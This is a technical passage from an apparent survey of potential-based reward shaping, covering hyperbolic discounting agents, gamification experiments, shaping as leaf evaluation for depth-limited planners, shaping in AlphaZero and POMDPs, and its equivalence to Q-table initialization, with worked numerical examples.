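$$Q^{N}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')+\max_\pi V^{\pi,1}(S')\big],$$

where V^{π,1} is the value of the remaining rewards under policy π, discounted as if one step had already passed. The sophisticated version replaces the best policy with the one the agent will really follow, choosing evenly between tied actions. Two rewards then differ by *naive potential shaping* if the second gives Q^N(s, a) − Φ(s) wherever the first gives Q^N(s, a), and *sophisticated potential shaping* is the same relation for the sophisticated values.

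A softmax over these values ignores such changes almost by definition, through the same cancellation as in the previous section. The theorems also show that in any problem whose episodes have a bounded length, a reward of each kind exists for every potential and can be constructed by working backwards from the last states. They further show that two rewards produce the same naive softmax policy only if they differ by naive potential shaping, and that the same holds for the sophisticated policy and sophisticated potential shaping.

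In the gym example, the construction with a potential of 18 on the state after exercising and zero elsewhere lowers the final reward from 30 to 12. To keep the value of exercising at −1, the reward for exercising must rise from −16 to −7, because −7 + 12/2 = −1. (Ordinary shaping with γ = 1 would raise that reward to 2.) At home, the naive agent's plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the result would now be worth −1 − 7/2 + 12/3 = −0.5 instead of 1, so the reward for buying must also rise, from −1 to 0.5, even though the potential is two steps away from the purchase.

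For the sophisticated agent, buying keeps its reward of −1, because this agent never expected to exercise. If it faces the naive version of the reward, where buying has a reward of 0.5, it buys and goes home. So the same change to the reward can leave one hyperbolic agent's behavior unchanged and alter another's, even when both have the same discount function and environment. A designer who wants this kind of invariance has to know the transitions, the discount function and how the agent deals with its own inconsistency, whereas ordinary shaping requires only γ.

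Skalse and Abate have no exact class for the resolute agent, because its behaviour can depend on the time step. Suppose it reaches a state where it can have 2 now or 3 one step later. If it starts there, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it gets there at step two of a longer journey, it still uses the weights from the start, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. Replacing γ at step t with d(t + 1)/d(t) would make the ordinary terms cancel for this agent, but the shaping reward would then depend on time as well as on the state.

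### What behaviour leaves open

Different agents ignore different changes to the reward, so a reward inferred from one agent's behaviour may be wrong for another. If we change the sophisticated agent's gym rewards so that exercising gives 0 and the next step gives −2, exercising is still worth 0 − 2/2 = −1 and buying is still worth −1. A softmax agent of this type therefore has the same action probabilities under both rewards. But an agent that doesn't discount gains 13 from the full programme under the original reward and loses 3 under the new one. The hyperbolic agent's behaviour therefore isn't enough to determine whether a patient person should exercise or stay at home.

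Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation. They require only that the agent can influence the probability of entering at least one state where the episode continues. Then, unless the observed agent's discount for the first step equals γ, for every reward there is a second one that produces the same softmax behaviour in that agent, whichever of the three types it is, but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting at rate γ. A companion theorem covers discount functions that differ only at later steps, but only for an environment they choose.

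The theorem doesn't require hyperbolic discounting. It also applies to two exponential discounters with different rates, as in the two-route example, where the behavior of an agent with γ′ = 0.4 cannot reveal whether the far route gives a reward of 2 late or 0.8 at once. The proof uses essentially the same method. It adds a reward for entering one state and subtracts a larger one for leaving it, with the ratio set by the observed agent's discounting.

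The result assumes that the observer knows the discount function and sees the exact policy, so more data from the same environment would not help. But a second environment with different delays could separate some of the candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that reduces ambiguity in this way for exponential discounters. Skalse and Abate leave open which of their three types fits people best.

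### Points for short-sighted people

If shaping can change what short-sighted agents do, a designer can try to use it to help them. The obvious potential is again the optimal state value V⋆, computed with the patient rate γ. The expected shaped reward of an action is then its advantage under the optimal policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that leaves the best path therefore loses reward immediately and can't make up for it later. This keeps the myopic agent on the best path at every γ′, and the naive and sophisticated agents on it under any discount function. In the gym with γ = 1, the shaped reward is exactly zero for the purchase, the exercise and the enjoyment, −13 for staying at home and −14 for leaving the gym.

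Lieder and Griffiths, in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, tried this on people in 2016. Gamification means adding points, levels and badges to activities that aren't games. They proposed computing the points from V⋆. Online players flew a plane between six cities over 24 rounds, gaining or losing points on each flight. Each round had a one-in-six chance of ending after every flight, which corresponds to γ = 5/6. The only profitable strategy was a loop of four flights worth 140, −30, −70 and −30. To follow it, players had to accept a loss of 70 points at Williamsville, where the other flight lost only 30.

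One group saw the true rewards. A second saw rewards shaped with V⋆ and shifted by a constant, so that the best flight from every city was worth 2 and the alternative was worth less. The constant is harmless here because players could not influence how long a round lasted. A third group saw rewards shaped with a potential roughly guessed from the distance to Smithsville, the most lucrative city. The fourth got a bonus of 50 for every flight that brought them closer to Smithsville and no penalty for flying away, the same mistake as in the bicycle experiment. Players didn't know that the map contained extra points, and Lieder and Griffiths scored everyone by the true rewards.

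| Points on the map | Median true score per round |
|---|---|
| True rewards only | −18.75 |
| Shaping with V⋆ | +5.00 |
| Shaping with the distance guess | −5.00 |
| Bonus for getting closer | −21.25 |

Both kinds of shaping beat the true rewards by statistically significant margins, and the bonus did not differ significantly from them. The conference paper reports 250 recruits, while a later account reports 200, of whom 186 remained after exclusions.

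Lieder and Griffiths suggest that designers can use the shaping theorem to predict when gamification will succeed. Their own data make relying on the theorem alone look risky, because the distance-based potential satisfies it and still worsened choices in three of the six cities. The rewards on the map suggest why. At Jonesville the correct flight originally cost 30 and the wrong one 70, but after shaping with the distance guess, the correct flight cost 22 and the wrong one 4. A player who plans far enough ahead will still choose the correct flight, as the theorem guarantees, but these players needed help because they didn't plan that far. For them the quality of the potential matters, and the theorem does not constrain it.

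In a second experiment, with 400 people, the points were stars with no cash value. When the stars showed the sum of the true reward and the shaping term, the median result rose from a loss of $0.73 per round to a gain of $0.17. Another display carried formally the same shaped reward but showed the shaping term in stars next to the money, so players had to add the two themselves. It had no significant effect (a loss of $0.50).

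The flight game hardly tests discounting. Because players took one to two seconds per choice, a reward four flights later came within seconds. Finding the best loop required looking four flights ahead, so limited planning is the more likely reason for their mistakes.

Delay matters more in the to-do list experiment that the team published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. The team offered 120 people $20 each for finishing five writing assignments within ten days. Scientific American reported that 85 per cent of those who used the tool finished, against 56 per cent of the others. People who got equal points for every task did no better than people with a plain list, so points alone don't explain the difference. A further experiment added a second project of five tasks that paid only $1. Optimised points cut the share of people who worked on it to 11 per cent, from 33 per cent with no points.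 But the completion rate for the $20 project was 42 per cent against 35, a gap that chance could easily produce, so the experiment did not clearly replicate the earlier rise in completion.

Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, tested the method in daily life with a chatbot that encouraged people to drink water before meals. In their model, a habit has a strength between 0 and 1. Acting on the habit strengthens it and takes effort equal to 1 minus its strength. The method awards exactly that many points, so they cancel the effort. Over a 40-day study, 43 people with points performed the behaviour 14.7 times on average. The 48 who had the same chatbot without points and the 51 who got neither feedback nor reminders both averaged 11.6. After the points stopped, the groups no longer differed, and participants who had received points did not report a stronger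 habit. This is what one would expect if the points changed the immediate reward but not how people discounted the future. No group received points from a simpler rule, so the study can't show that the formula mattered. It is also not an independent replication, since Lieder led this work too.

The gamification work assumes that steep discounting is what holds people back in such tasks, but this is not certain. *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* found that people who discount rewards more steeply also procrastinate more on a long task, after earlier studies had found no correlation. The link appeared when the researchers measured progress over the whole course of the work, but not when they used a questionnaire or only the day people finished.

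## Planners that search only a few steps ahead

A planner can discount every reward at the right rate and still make mistakes because it searches too few steps ahead. A chess program simulates a number of moves and then evaluates the position it reaches, usually long before the game ends. The players in the flight game had a similar problem, since they needed to look four flights ahead to find the profitable loop.

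A planner with lookahead depth H simulates each possible plan for H steps from its current state, adds up the discounted rewards, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest total. It then searches again from the state it reaches. Each search ignores rewards after step H.

### Shaping as a judgement about the last state

The cancellation from the first section holds for any number of steps, so it also applies to a search that stops after H of them. But the search usually stops before the episode ends, so the last potential need not be zero:

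$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved this as a lemma in 2011. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan, so it can't affect the choice. The term γ^HΦ(s_H) does depend on the plan, and it has a familiar form. Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 that a chess program should add an estimate of future value at the last position of each line it searches, which is a leaf evaluation. Shaping a depth-H planner with Φ is therefore the same as leaving its reward alone and giving it Φ as a leaf evaluation. (Shaping a Q-learner is likewise equivalent to changing its initial values.)

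The formula for general discount functions in the previous section gives the same answer. A depth-H planner weights the first H rewards by γ^t and all later ones by zero, so the coefficient γd(t − 1) − d(t) is zero for every state before the last and γ^H for the last. The planner also resembles the naive hyperbolic discounter because it assumes it will carry out its plan, though it may replace that plan one step later.

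In the two-route example, a depth-1 planner values the near route A at 1 − ψ and the far route B at 0.9φ − ψ. It takes A without shaping and switches to B once φ exceeds 10/9 (about 1.11). A depth-2 planner searches both routes to their end, where the potential is zero, so it values A at 1 − ψ and B at 1.8 − ψ whatever φ is. The table shows how often each planner takes B if it chooses by softmax with β = 1.

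| Planner | No shaping | φ = 2 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 0.269 | 0.690 | 0.057 |
| Depth 2 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 |

With φ = 2, the potential of m equals its true value, and the depth-1 planner makes the same choices as the depth-2 planner. With φ = −2, the depth-1 planner does much worse than it does without shaping. Under the 1999 theorem, both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged.

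Applying Grześ's rule inside the search, by setting the potential to zero wherever a simulated trajectory stops, would make the depth-1 planner invariant. Route B would then be worth −ψ and A would be worth 1 − ψ, so the planner would take A under every potential, and shaping could not improve its choice.

A bad potential can do more lasting damage because the planner searches again after every step. Suppose once more that the agent can wait at m without reward, and let φ be 3. Leaving m at once is worth 2, apart from the constant −φ that all plans share. Waiting until the search ends is worth 0.9^H × 3, which is 2.7 at depth 1, 2.43 at depth 2 and 2.19 at depth 3. At any of these depths, the planner waits, searches again and gets the same values, so it keeps waiting and never collects its reward. At depth 4, waiting is worth only 1.97, so the planner leaves immediately.

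### How far a potential can push a search

Shaping is less able to change a deeper planner's choice because the factor γ^H shrinks as the depth H grows. To get a bound, let Q_H(s, a) be the best expected return over H steps for a plan that starts with action a in state s. Let Φ_max and Φ_min be the highest and lowest potentials among the states where the search can stop. If an episode can end within H steps, these states include terminal states, which have potential zero.

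Apart from the shared −Φ(s₀), shaping adds at least γ^HΦ_min and at most γ^HΦ_max to the expected return of every plan. The value of the best plan for each action therefore also rises by an amount between these limits. Two actions can move relative to each other by no more than the difference, so shaping cannot change the planner's choice if

$$Q_H(s,a_1)-Q_H(s,a_2)>\gamma^H(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min}),$$

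where a₁ and a₂ are the best and second-best actions without shaping. For a softmax planner there is no such threshold, but the same argument limits how much shaping can move the log-odds of two actions to β times the right-hand side.

In the two-route example, the bound is tight for positive potentials. At depth 1 the gap is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.9φ, so the guarantee fails at φ = 10/9, exactly where the planner's choice flips. In other cases the bound can be very loose. In the waiting example at depth 4, leaving at once is only 0.2 better than waiting one step and then leaving, while the right-hand side is 1.97, so the guarantee fails even though the planner still makes the right choice.

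With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the factor falls slowly:

| Depth H | γ^H | Gap that is safe from any potential with a range of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | above 9.04 |
| 100 | 0.366 | above 3.66 |
| 500 | 0.007 | above 0.07 |

With γ = 0.99, a ten-step search keeps about nine tenths of the potential of the last state it reaches. With γ = 0.9, the fraction is 0.349 at depth 10 and about 0.00003 at depth 100, so the effect depends heavily on the planner's discount factor.

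The gap on the left-hand side is also often zero. If the only reward in a task lies beyond the search depth, every plan has a truncated return of zero, and the potential alone determines the choice. Designers most often turn to shaping in tasks with rare rewards. For any finite search depth H, if one action can lead after H steps to a state that the others can't reach by then, a large enough potential on that state will always make the planner choose that action.

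### Three ways to search, and the errors they add

So far the planner has examined every possibility within its depth and computed exact averages, which Sorg and colleagues call full finite-horizon planning. It builds a tree with a branch for every action and every state that could follow, then works up from the values at the bottom, averaging over the possible next states and taking the maximum over actions. Its only error is that it ignores what happens after step H. Evaluating each leaf with the optimal state value V⋆ adds the exact value of what follows under optimal play, so this planner acts optimally at any depth when Φ = V⋆.

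Such trees quickly become too large. In 1999 Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed sparse sampling, which draws only C next states for each action. The values in the tree then depend on which states are drawn. They are also too high on average, because the planner takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. This overestimation happens at every level, and the errors accumulate on the way up the tree.

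Sparse sampling still has to grow an exponential tree. With four actions and C = 2, a search of depth 3 has 8³ = 512 leaves. UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006, simulates N separate trajectories instead and concentrates on the actions that have done well. In each state on the way, it picks the action with the highest sum of average return so far and a bonus,

$$Q(s,a,d)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}},$$

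where n(s, d) counts the visits to state s at depth d and n(s, a, d) counts how often the planner tried action a there. The bonus makes it return now and then to actions that it has neglected.

UCT estimates an action's value by averaging the returns from every simulation that took it, including those that went on to explore worse actions. If the next state offers two actions, worth 1 and 0, and UCT tries the better one four times and the worse one once, it values that state at 0.8 instead of 1. Sorg and colleagues call this search-control bias. It disappears as the number of simulations, N, grows, so the estimates approach those of full planning at the same depth.

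The lemma concerns returns, and Sorg and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee identical behaviour from every approximate planner. It does guarantee it for these three. At a node that UCT reaches after d steps, for example, every action's average contains the same −Φ(s_d), so UCT ranks the actions there as it would with a leaf evaluation. But a planner that abandons a line as soon as its running total falls below some threshold would respond to the individual shaping terms, so shaping and leaf evaluation would no longer be equivalent for it.

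### Giving an agent a reward that is not the designer's own

If a planner makes errors throughout its tree, correcting the values at the leaves may not be the best remedy. Consider two paths that start and end in the same states but pass through different ones in between. Every potential adds the same amount to both paths, but an arbitrary reward could penalize the agent for passing through a middle state on only one of them. Sorg and colleagues use this example to prove that rewards in general can express preferences that potentials and leaf evaluations can't.

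It follows that the designer faces a choice of reward even when there is no doubt about what the designer wants. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, sets this out with two separate reward functions. The designer's reward R_O measures how well the agent has done, and the agent's reward R guides its planning. The best R is

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U_{R_O}(h)\,\big|\,h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\big].$$

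Here G(R) is the agent with reward R, M is the environment, h is the history the agent produces by acting in M, and U_{R_O}(h) is the return of that history under the designer's reward, R_O. Singh and colleagues posed the problem in 2009 for animals, with evolution as the designer. If R_O is among the candidates, the best candidate can't do worse than R_O. If the agent already optimises R_O perfectly, no other reward can improve its return under R_O.

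Sorg simulated a bird that hunts worms at the ends of three corridors, using full finite-horizon search at depths from 0 to 9. The next worm can be up to eight steps away. If the bird's search is too shallow to reach it, the bird has no reason to prefer any direction and wanders at random. Sorg added a reward for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place. This made shallow planners sweep the corridors systematically and eat more worms. At depths of 8 and 9, none of the rewards Sorg tested did better than the designer's own.

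The potential V⋆ would also work for this planner, but the designer would have to solve the whole problem to compute it. The designer can add the bonus for neglected actions without knowing where the worms are.

The best reward for a limited agent can reverse the designer's preferences. In another of Sorg's experiments, a learner can eat worms worth 0.04 each or use a worm as bait to catch a fish worth 1. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. When the learner had between 12,000 and 25,000 steps in total, the best reward Sorg found was positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, because the learner had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from the skill. From 26,000 steps on, the signs switched. Potential-based shaping cannot produce such a reversal, because it preserves the ranking of policies.

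### The Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues compared potentials with unrestricted rewards in random 5×5 mazes with 8 pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned 1 and sent the agent back to the start. Falling into a pit earned nothing and also sent it back. The agents learned from experience how the maze worked, and almost always took the action with the highest value at the root of their search trees.

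Some agents planned with an unrestricted reward, a table with one number for every combination of state, action and next state. Others planned with a potential, a table with one number per state. A gradient method adjusted each table during the run to increase the designer's reward. A third group learned a value function with SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, and used it as the potential. A fourth group received the exact V⋆.

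In the first experiment, the agents used sparse sampling with C = 2 at depths from 1 to 4, and each move had a one-in-five chance of accidentally going sideways. Each learning curve averaged 100 trials. With the designer's reward alone, deeper search did better. With V⋆ as the leaf evaluation, the order reversed, and depth 1 beat depth 3. V⋆ supplies nearly everything that a depth-1 search leaves out. A depth-3 search leaves out less, and its two extra layers of sampling add errors that the leaf evaluation can't remove. For example, a single unlucky sample that ends in a pit can ruin the estimate for a good route.

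Unrestricted rewards beat the learned potentials at every depth and brought the agents close to optimal behaviour. They can affect every level of the tree, for instance by making risky squares more or less attractive. However, the gradient method had clearly not found the best potential, because its potentials did worse than those from SARSA, which the same table could have held. The argument about paths explains why unrestricted rewards should have an advantage, but this experiment probably exaggerates its size.

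The second experiment removed the accidental moves, which eliminated error from sampling the next state but left search-control bias. UCT agents simulated 100 trajectories per decision at depths from 1 to 15, and each curve averaged 50 trials. Deeper planners again gained less from a leaf evaluation, with a tuned potential working better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5, the tuned potential also beat the optimal value function, V⋆. Designers who follow the usual advice to approximate V⋆ may therefore give a limited planner the wrong potential.

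Sorg's dissertation also reports experiments with the board game Othello, where the potential was a weighted sum over the 64 squares, counting the agent's pieces as +1 and the opponent's as −1. The alternative reward used the same sum for the position after each move but did not subtract the sum for the position before it. Dropping the subtraction resembles the mistake in the bicycle experiment, but here a gradient method tuned the weights to suit the agent. UCT players with either kind of reward played against an opponent that searched to the same depth using the designer's reward.

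At depth 2 the rival reward had no advantage over potentials. At depth 16 it beat all of them. At depth 32 it did not differ significantly from the best potential, and Sorg suspects that 100 trajectories were too few there for any reward to correct the bias. At depth 16, potentials that a SARSA learner updated during play helped at first and then got worse. He attributes this to SARSA's updates, which move the potential toward the optimal value regardless of how well the planner plays with it.

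The results above leave out the computation needed to find a good reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) included it by giving each agent a fixed amount of computing time per decision, which the agent could spend on deeper search or divide between search and improving its own reward. In a small foraging task, agents with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision did better when they divided the time. With more time, they did better when they kept the designer's reward and searched deeper, and at depth 11 they acted optimally with that reward. In Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision for the largest search, but players that learned one still did better than players that used the same amount of time without learning one. The case for changing the reward is therefore strongest for agents with little computing time per decision.

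### Shaping inside AlphaZero

Modern game programs already have a leaf evaluation. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains a neural network through self-play to predict the winner from a position. Its tree search uses this prediction wherever a line of search ends.

With a shaped reward, the last state in a plan contributes γ^H(L + Φ) to the plan's value, where L is the planner's existing leaf evaluation. If the planner learned L perfectly under the shaped reward, L is V⋆ − Φ, so the potential cancels and shaping leaves the planner's choices unchanged at any depth. If L still estimates value under the original reward, the planner adds the potential to that estimate. In the two-route example with φ = −2, a depth-1 planner with the updated estimate of 4 for m values B at −1.8 + 3.6 = 1.8, leaving out the shared −ψ. With the old estimate of 2, it values B at −1.8 + 1.8 = 0 and takes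 the near route.

Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, deliberately left the two out of step. Their network learned to predict the outcome of Othello games without shaping, and during search they replaced its prediction v with

$$v'=v+0.15\,\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{\text{leaf}})-\Phi(s_{\text{parent}})\big],$$

where the parent is the position one move before the leaf. The potential combined seven rules of thumb, such as holding corners and having many legal moves.

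This formula keeps the potential of the leaf's parent, which varies from line to line. Shaping every step would leave only the potentials of the leaf and of the position where the search began, and the latter is the same for all lines. With γ = 1, two leaves that both have a potential of 0.5 receive +0.06 and −0.06 if their parents have potentials of 0.1 and 0.9. Neither the 1999 theorem nor the equivalence with a leaf evaluation covers such an addition.

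Boeckx and Neyt counted how many rounds of training each version needed before it won 75 per cent of its games against level 30 of Edax, a strong Othello engine. All versions played these test games with 200 simulations per move and no shaping, so the results show how shaping affected training. The version that shaped only the search did slightly worse than plain AlphaZero. The version that instead trained the network to predict the potential as a side task did slightly better, though not always. The weight on this task fell from 1.0 to 0.1 over 20 rounds. Only the version that combined both methods consistently did better than plain AlphaZero, and its advantage shrank as the number of simulations during training rose.

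Boeckx and Neyt think that a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance, which fits the general pattern that potentials matter less to stronger planners. But their formula is not ordinary shaping, and using it alone brought no improvement. They present the work as an initial assessment on a single game.

### Planning when the agent cannot see everything

A short search especially hurts an agent that has to gather information first, because gathering it takes time now and helps only later. In planning theory, such an agent is represented by its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world. The agent plans over beliefs as other planners do over states, so a designer can assign potentials to beliefs.

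In 2013, Eck, Soh and colleagues tried this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. A POMDP is a Markov decision process whose states the agent can't fully observe. In their test problem, RockSample, a robot earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one and earns 10 for leaving the grid. It can't tell good rocks from bad without checking them. A planner with a short horizon tends to abandon the rocks and take the certain 10 for leaving.

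Every potential that Eck and colleagues tested raised the true reward at the shortest horizons, and none made it significantly worse at longer ones. The best potential by far gave priority to being certain about all the rocks before leaving. General measures of certainty or of closeness to an unchecked rock helped less. Because the robot searched the complete tree up to its horizon, each potential acted as a leaf evaluation. The best one corrected the specific mistake that the short horizon caused. *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, applies potentials to a related problem, in which the agent is unsure how its environment works and exact planning is generally intractable.

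*Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) describes a planner that uses sampled search in continuous worlds, with a potential that rises as the agent becomes more certain. Fischer and Taş report large improvements in problems where gathering information is essential. They also state that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged over an infinite horizon, but this does not guarantee the same for the finite searches their planner runs.

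Besides the usual discounted term, Fischer and Taş test a version that adds the plain change in certainty, without γ. For an agent that discounts by γ, this leaves a remainder of (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) times the potential at every intermediate step t, as ordinary shaping does for a myopic agent. Deeper search doesn't remove that remainder, so even a planner with unlimited lookahead could find it worthwhile to gather information early that it will never use.

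## Q-learning stopped before it converges

A planner knows the rewards and where its actions lead. A learner has to discover both by acting, and its training often ends before its estimates have settled. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry is the learner's current estimate of the optimal action value. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, it computes the error

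$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

and adds αδ to Q(s, a), where the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The first two terms are a fresh estimate of the action's value, namely the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The update moves the old entry a fraction α of the way towards it. If s′ ends the episode, its value is zero.

The fresh estimate relies on other entries in the table, which are wrong at first, so a late reward affects the values of earlier steps only one step at a time. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α suitably, the table converges to the optimal action values from any initial values. Under shaped rewards it converges to those optimal values minus Φ(s), so the greedy policy is the same. Before convergence, the table still depends on its initial values.

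### A potential is a starting table

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives shaped rewards and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀ + Φ, which adds Φ(s) to every entry for state s. Both learn from the same sequence of states, actions and original rewards, with the same learning rate. Wiewiora proves by induction that their tables always differ by exactly Φ.

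At the start this holds by construction. Suppose it still holds after some number of updates, and write Q for the current table of the learner with shaped rewards. The other learner's table is then Q + Φ, and its next error is

$$\begin{aligned}\delta&=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big)-\big(Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big)\\&=r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).\end{aligned}$$

Φ(s′) can be moved outside the maximum because it is the same for every action in s′. The second line is the error of the learner with shaped rewards. Both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount, and their tables still differ by Φ. On a final step, the argument holds only if Φ(s′) = 0, because both learners fix the value of s′ at zero.

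For the two learners to behave alike as well, they must choose actions using only the differences between the action values in a state, as greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax rules do. They then have the same probabilities for their first action, so they are equally likely to have any given first experience. If they have the same experience, they make the same update and have the same probabilities for the second action, and so on. The equivalence therefore also covers learners that gather their own experience. Wiewiora extends it to Sarsa and other methods that learn from temporal-difference errors, which can include the critic in a policy-gradient method.

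The potential also has to stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that if it changes over time, no single change to the initial table reproduces its effect on learning. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a more serious failure in a method that learns its potential from a person's advice during training. That potential depends on the action as well as the state, and the method lowers each action's value by the action's current potential. Starting the potential at zero therefore doesn't protect the ranking of actions, although the method's inventors thought it would.

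### The two routes, sweep by sweep

In the two-route example, suppose every entry starts at zero, α = 0.5 and the potential of s0 stays at ψ = 0. In each sweep the learner tries the near route A, then the far route B, then the only action at m. Without shaping, the first sweep raises the entry for A to 0.5. The entry for B stays at zero, since B gives no reward and the entry for m is still zero. The entry for m then rises to 1. The entry for B first rises in the second sweep, when its update uses the new entry for m.

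The table shows the entries after each sweep, with the entry for m in brackets. A has the same entry in all three cases.

| Sweep | A | B, no shaping | B, φ = 2 | B, φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 (1) | 0.9 (0) | −0.9 (2) |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 (1.5) | 1.35 (0) | −0.45 (3) |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.9 (1.75) | 1.575 (0) | 0.225 (3.5) |
| 4 | 0.938 | 1.238 (1.875) | 1.688 (0) | 0.788 (3.75) |
| 5 | 0.969 | 1.463 (1.938) | 1.744 (0) | 1.181 (3.875) |
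| Limit | 1 | 1.8 (2) | 1.8 (0) | 1.8 (4) |

The greedy choice becomes B after sweep 1 with φ = 2, after sweep 3 without shaping and after sweep 5 with φ = −2. If training stops at sweep 2, the learner with φ = 2 takes the far route and has no regret. The other two take the near route and have a regret of 0.8. A softmax learner with β = 1, also stopped at sweep 2, would take B with probability 0.646 with φ = 2, 0.426 without shaping and 0.231 with φ = −2.

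After n sweeps, the potential has added 0.9φn/2ⁿ to B's lead over A. That is 0.45φ at sweep 2 and less than 0.01φ at sweep 10. The effect fades fast, but after any number of sweeps, some potential is still large enough to change which route the learner prefers. With φ = −90, for example, the learner still prefers the near route after ten sweeps.

The differences between shaped and unshaped learning disappear if each state's potential is subtracted from its initial table entries. With φ = 2, the entry for m starts at −2 instead of zero. In the first sweep B gets 0.5 × (1.8 − 0.9 × 2) = 0, as it does without shaping, and the entry for m rises to −1, which is the unshaped entry of 1 minus the potential. The same relationship holds in every later sweep.

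Shaping changes the initial Q-table relative to the values that Q-learning converges to. An agent model holds the initial table fixed, so Q-learning stopped early is not invariant to shaping. Starting each shaped learner from Q₀ − Φ would make it invariant, but this requires knowing Φ. A learner that receives only the shaped reward, without knowing how it was constructed, will start from its usual table.

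### Potentials that are the same everywhere

In the sweeps above, the learner tried every action equally often. A learner that chooses its own actions can respond even to a potential that has the same value at every non-terminal state.

Take a purely greedy learner that starts from a table of zeros and breaks ties in favour of A. Without shaping it tries A, raises that entry to 0.5 and never tries anything else. Now give both s0 and m a potential of 2. A pays −1, B pays −0.2 and the step out of m pays 0. The learner tries A and lowers its entry to −0.5, so it tries B next, whose entry drops only to −0.1. From then on it takes the far route every time. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a constant potential of 2 is the same as starting every entry at 2, which is high enough that any action looks disappointing once the learner has tried it. (The convergence guarantee doesn't cover a learner that never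 explores. One that explores occasionally has a slower version of the same problem.)

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when shaping helps. If every Q-table entry starts at Q_init and the episode doesn't end on that step, the first update to an entry raises it exactly when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. A useful potential should therefore put the shaped reward above this threshold for good steps and below it for bad ones.

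Even a perfect potential can be of little help if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used V⋆ as the potential, so only the best actions earned a shaped reward as high as zero. Learners whose Q-values all started at 1 or all started at −1 still had not converged after 100,000 steps. Q-values that start at 1 all fall at first, so the learner has to try every action, often several times. With a start of −1, the Q-value of a poor action can rise after the learner tries it, so the learner keeps repeating that action. Starting from zero worked much better, though the policy took a while to become stable.

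Designers can fix the mismatch without touching the table by shifting the potential of every non-terminal state:

$$\Phi_b(s)=\Phi(s)-\frac{b}{1-\gamma},\qquad b=(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}-r_{\text{step}}.$$

The shift adds b to the reward of every step that does not end the episode. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the learner then behaves as if it had the original rewards and an initial table of Φ(s) + r_step/(1 − γ), where r_step is the task's ordinary reward per step. The second term is the value of collecting that reward forever without reaching the goal. So the table starts low, and a step to a state with sufficiently higher potential immediately raises that step's entry.

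In grid experiments with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, Müller and Kudenko tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the matching bias (b = −0.05, 0 and 0.05) led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 for every step, the matching bias worked less reliably, as some of the five runs converged very quickly and others not at all. When Q-values start at zero, this bias lowers the potential of non-terminal states by 20, so a step that ends an episode earns an extra 20. The learner received this even when the episode ended only because it reached the 250-step limit, and some runs then kept returning to where that had happened.

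Adding a constant to the potential can't give every shaping reward the right sign. Suppose the potential Φ on a 25-by-25 grid rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, 48 steps away. Each correct step adds 1/48 to the potential, but with γ = 0.95 its shaping reward is negative wherever Φ is above about 0.4. Subtracting 1 from all the potentials makes the rewards for correct steps positive, but it also rewards steps away from the goal in the part of the grid furthest from it. Müller and Kudenko therefore use an exponential potential, 32^Φ. On this grid, each correct step multiplies it by 1.075, which is enough to outweigh the discount everywhere.

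### When a neural network replaces the table

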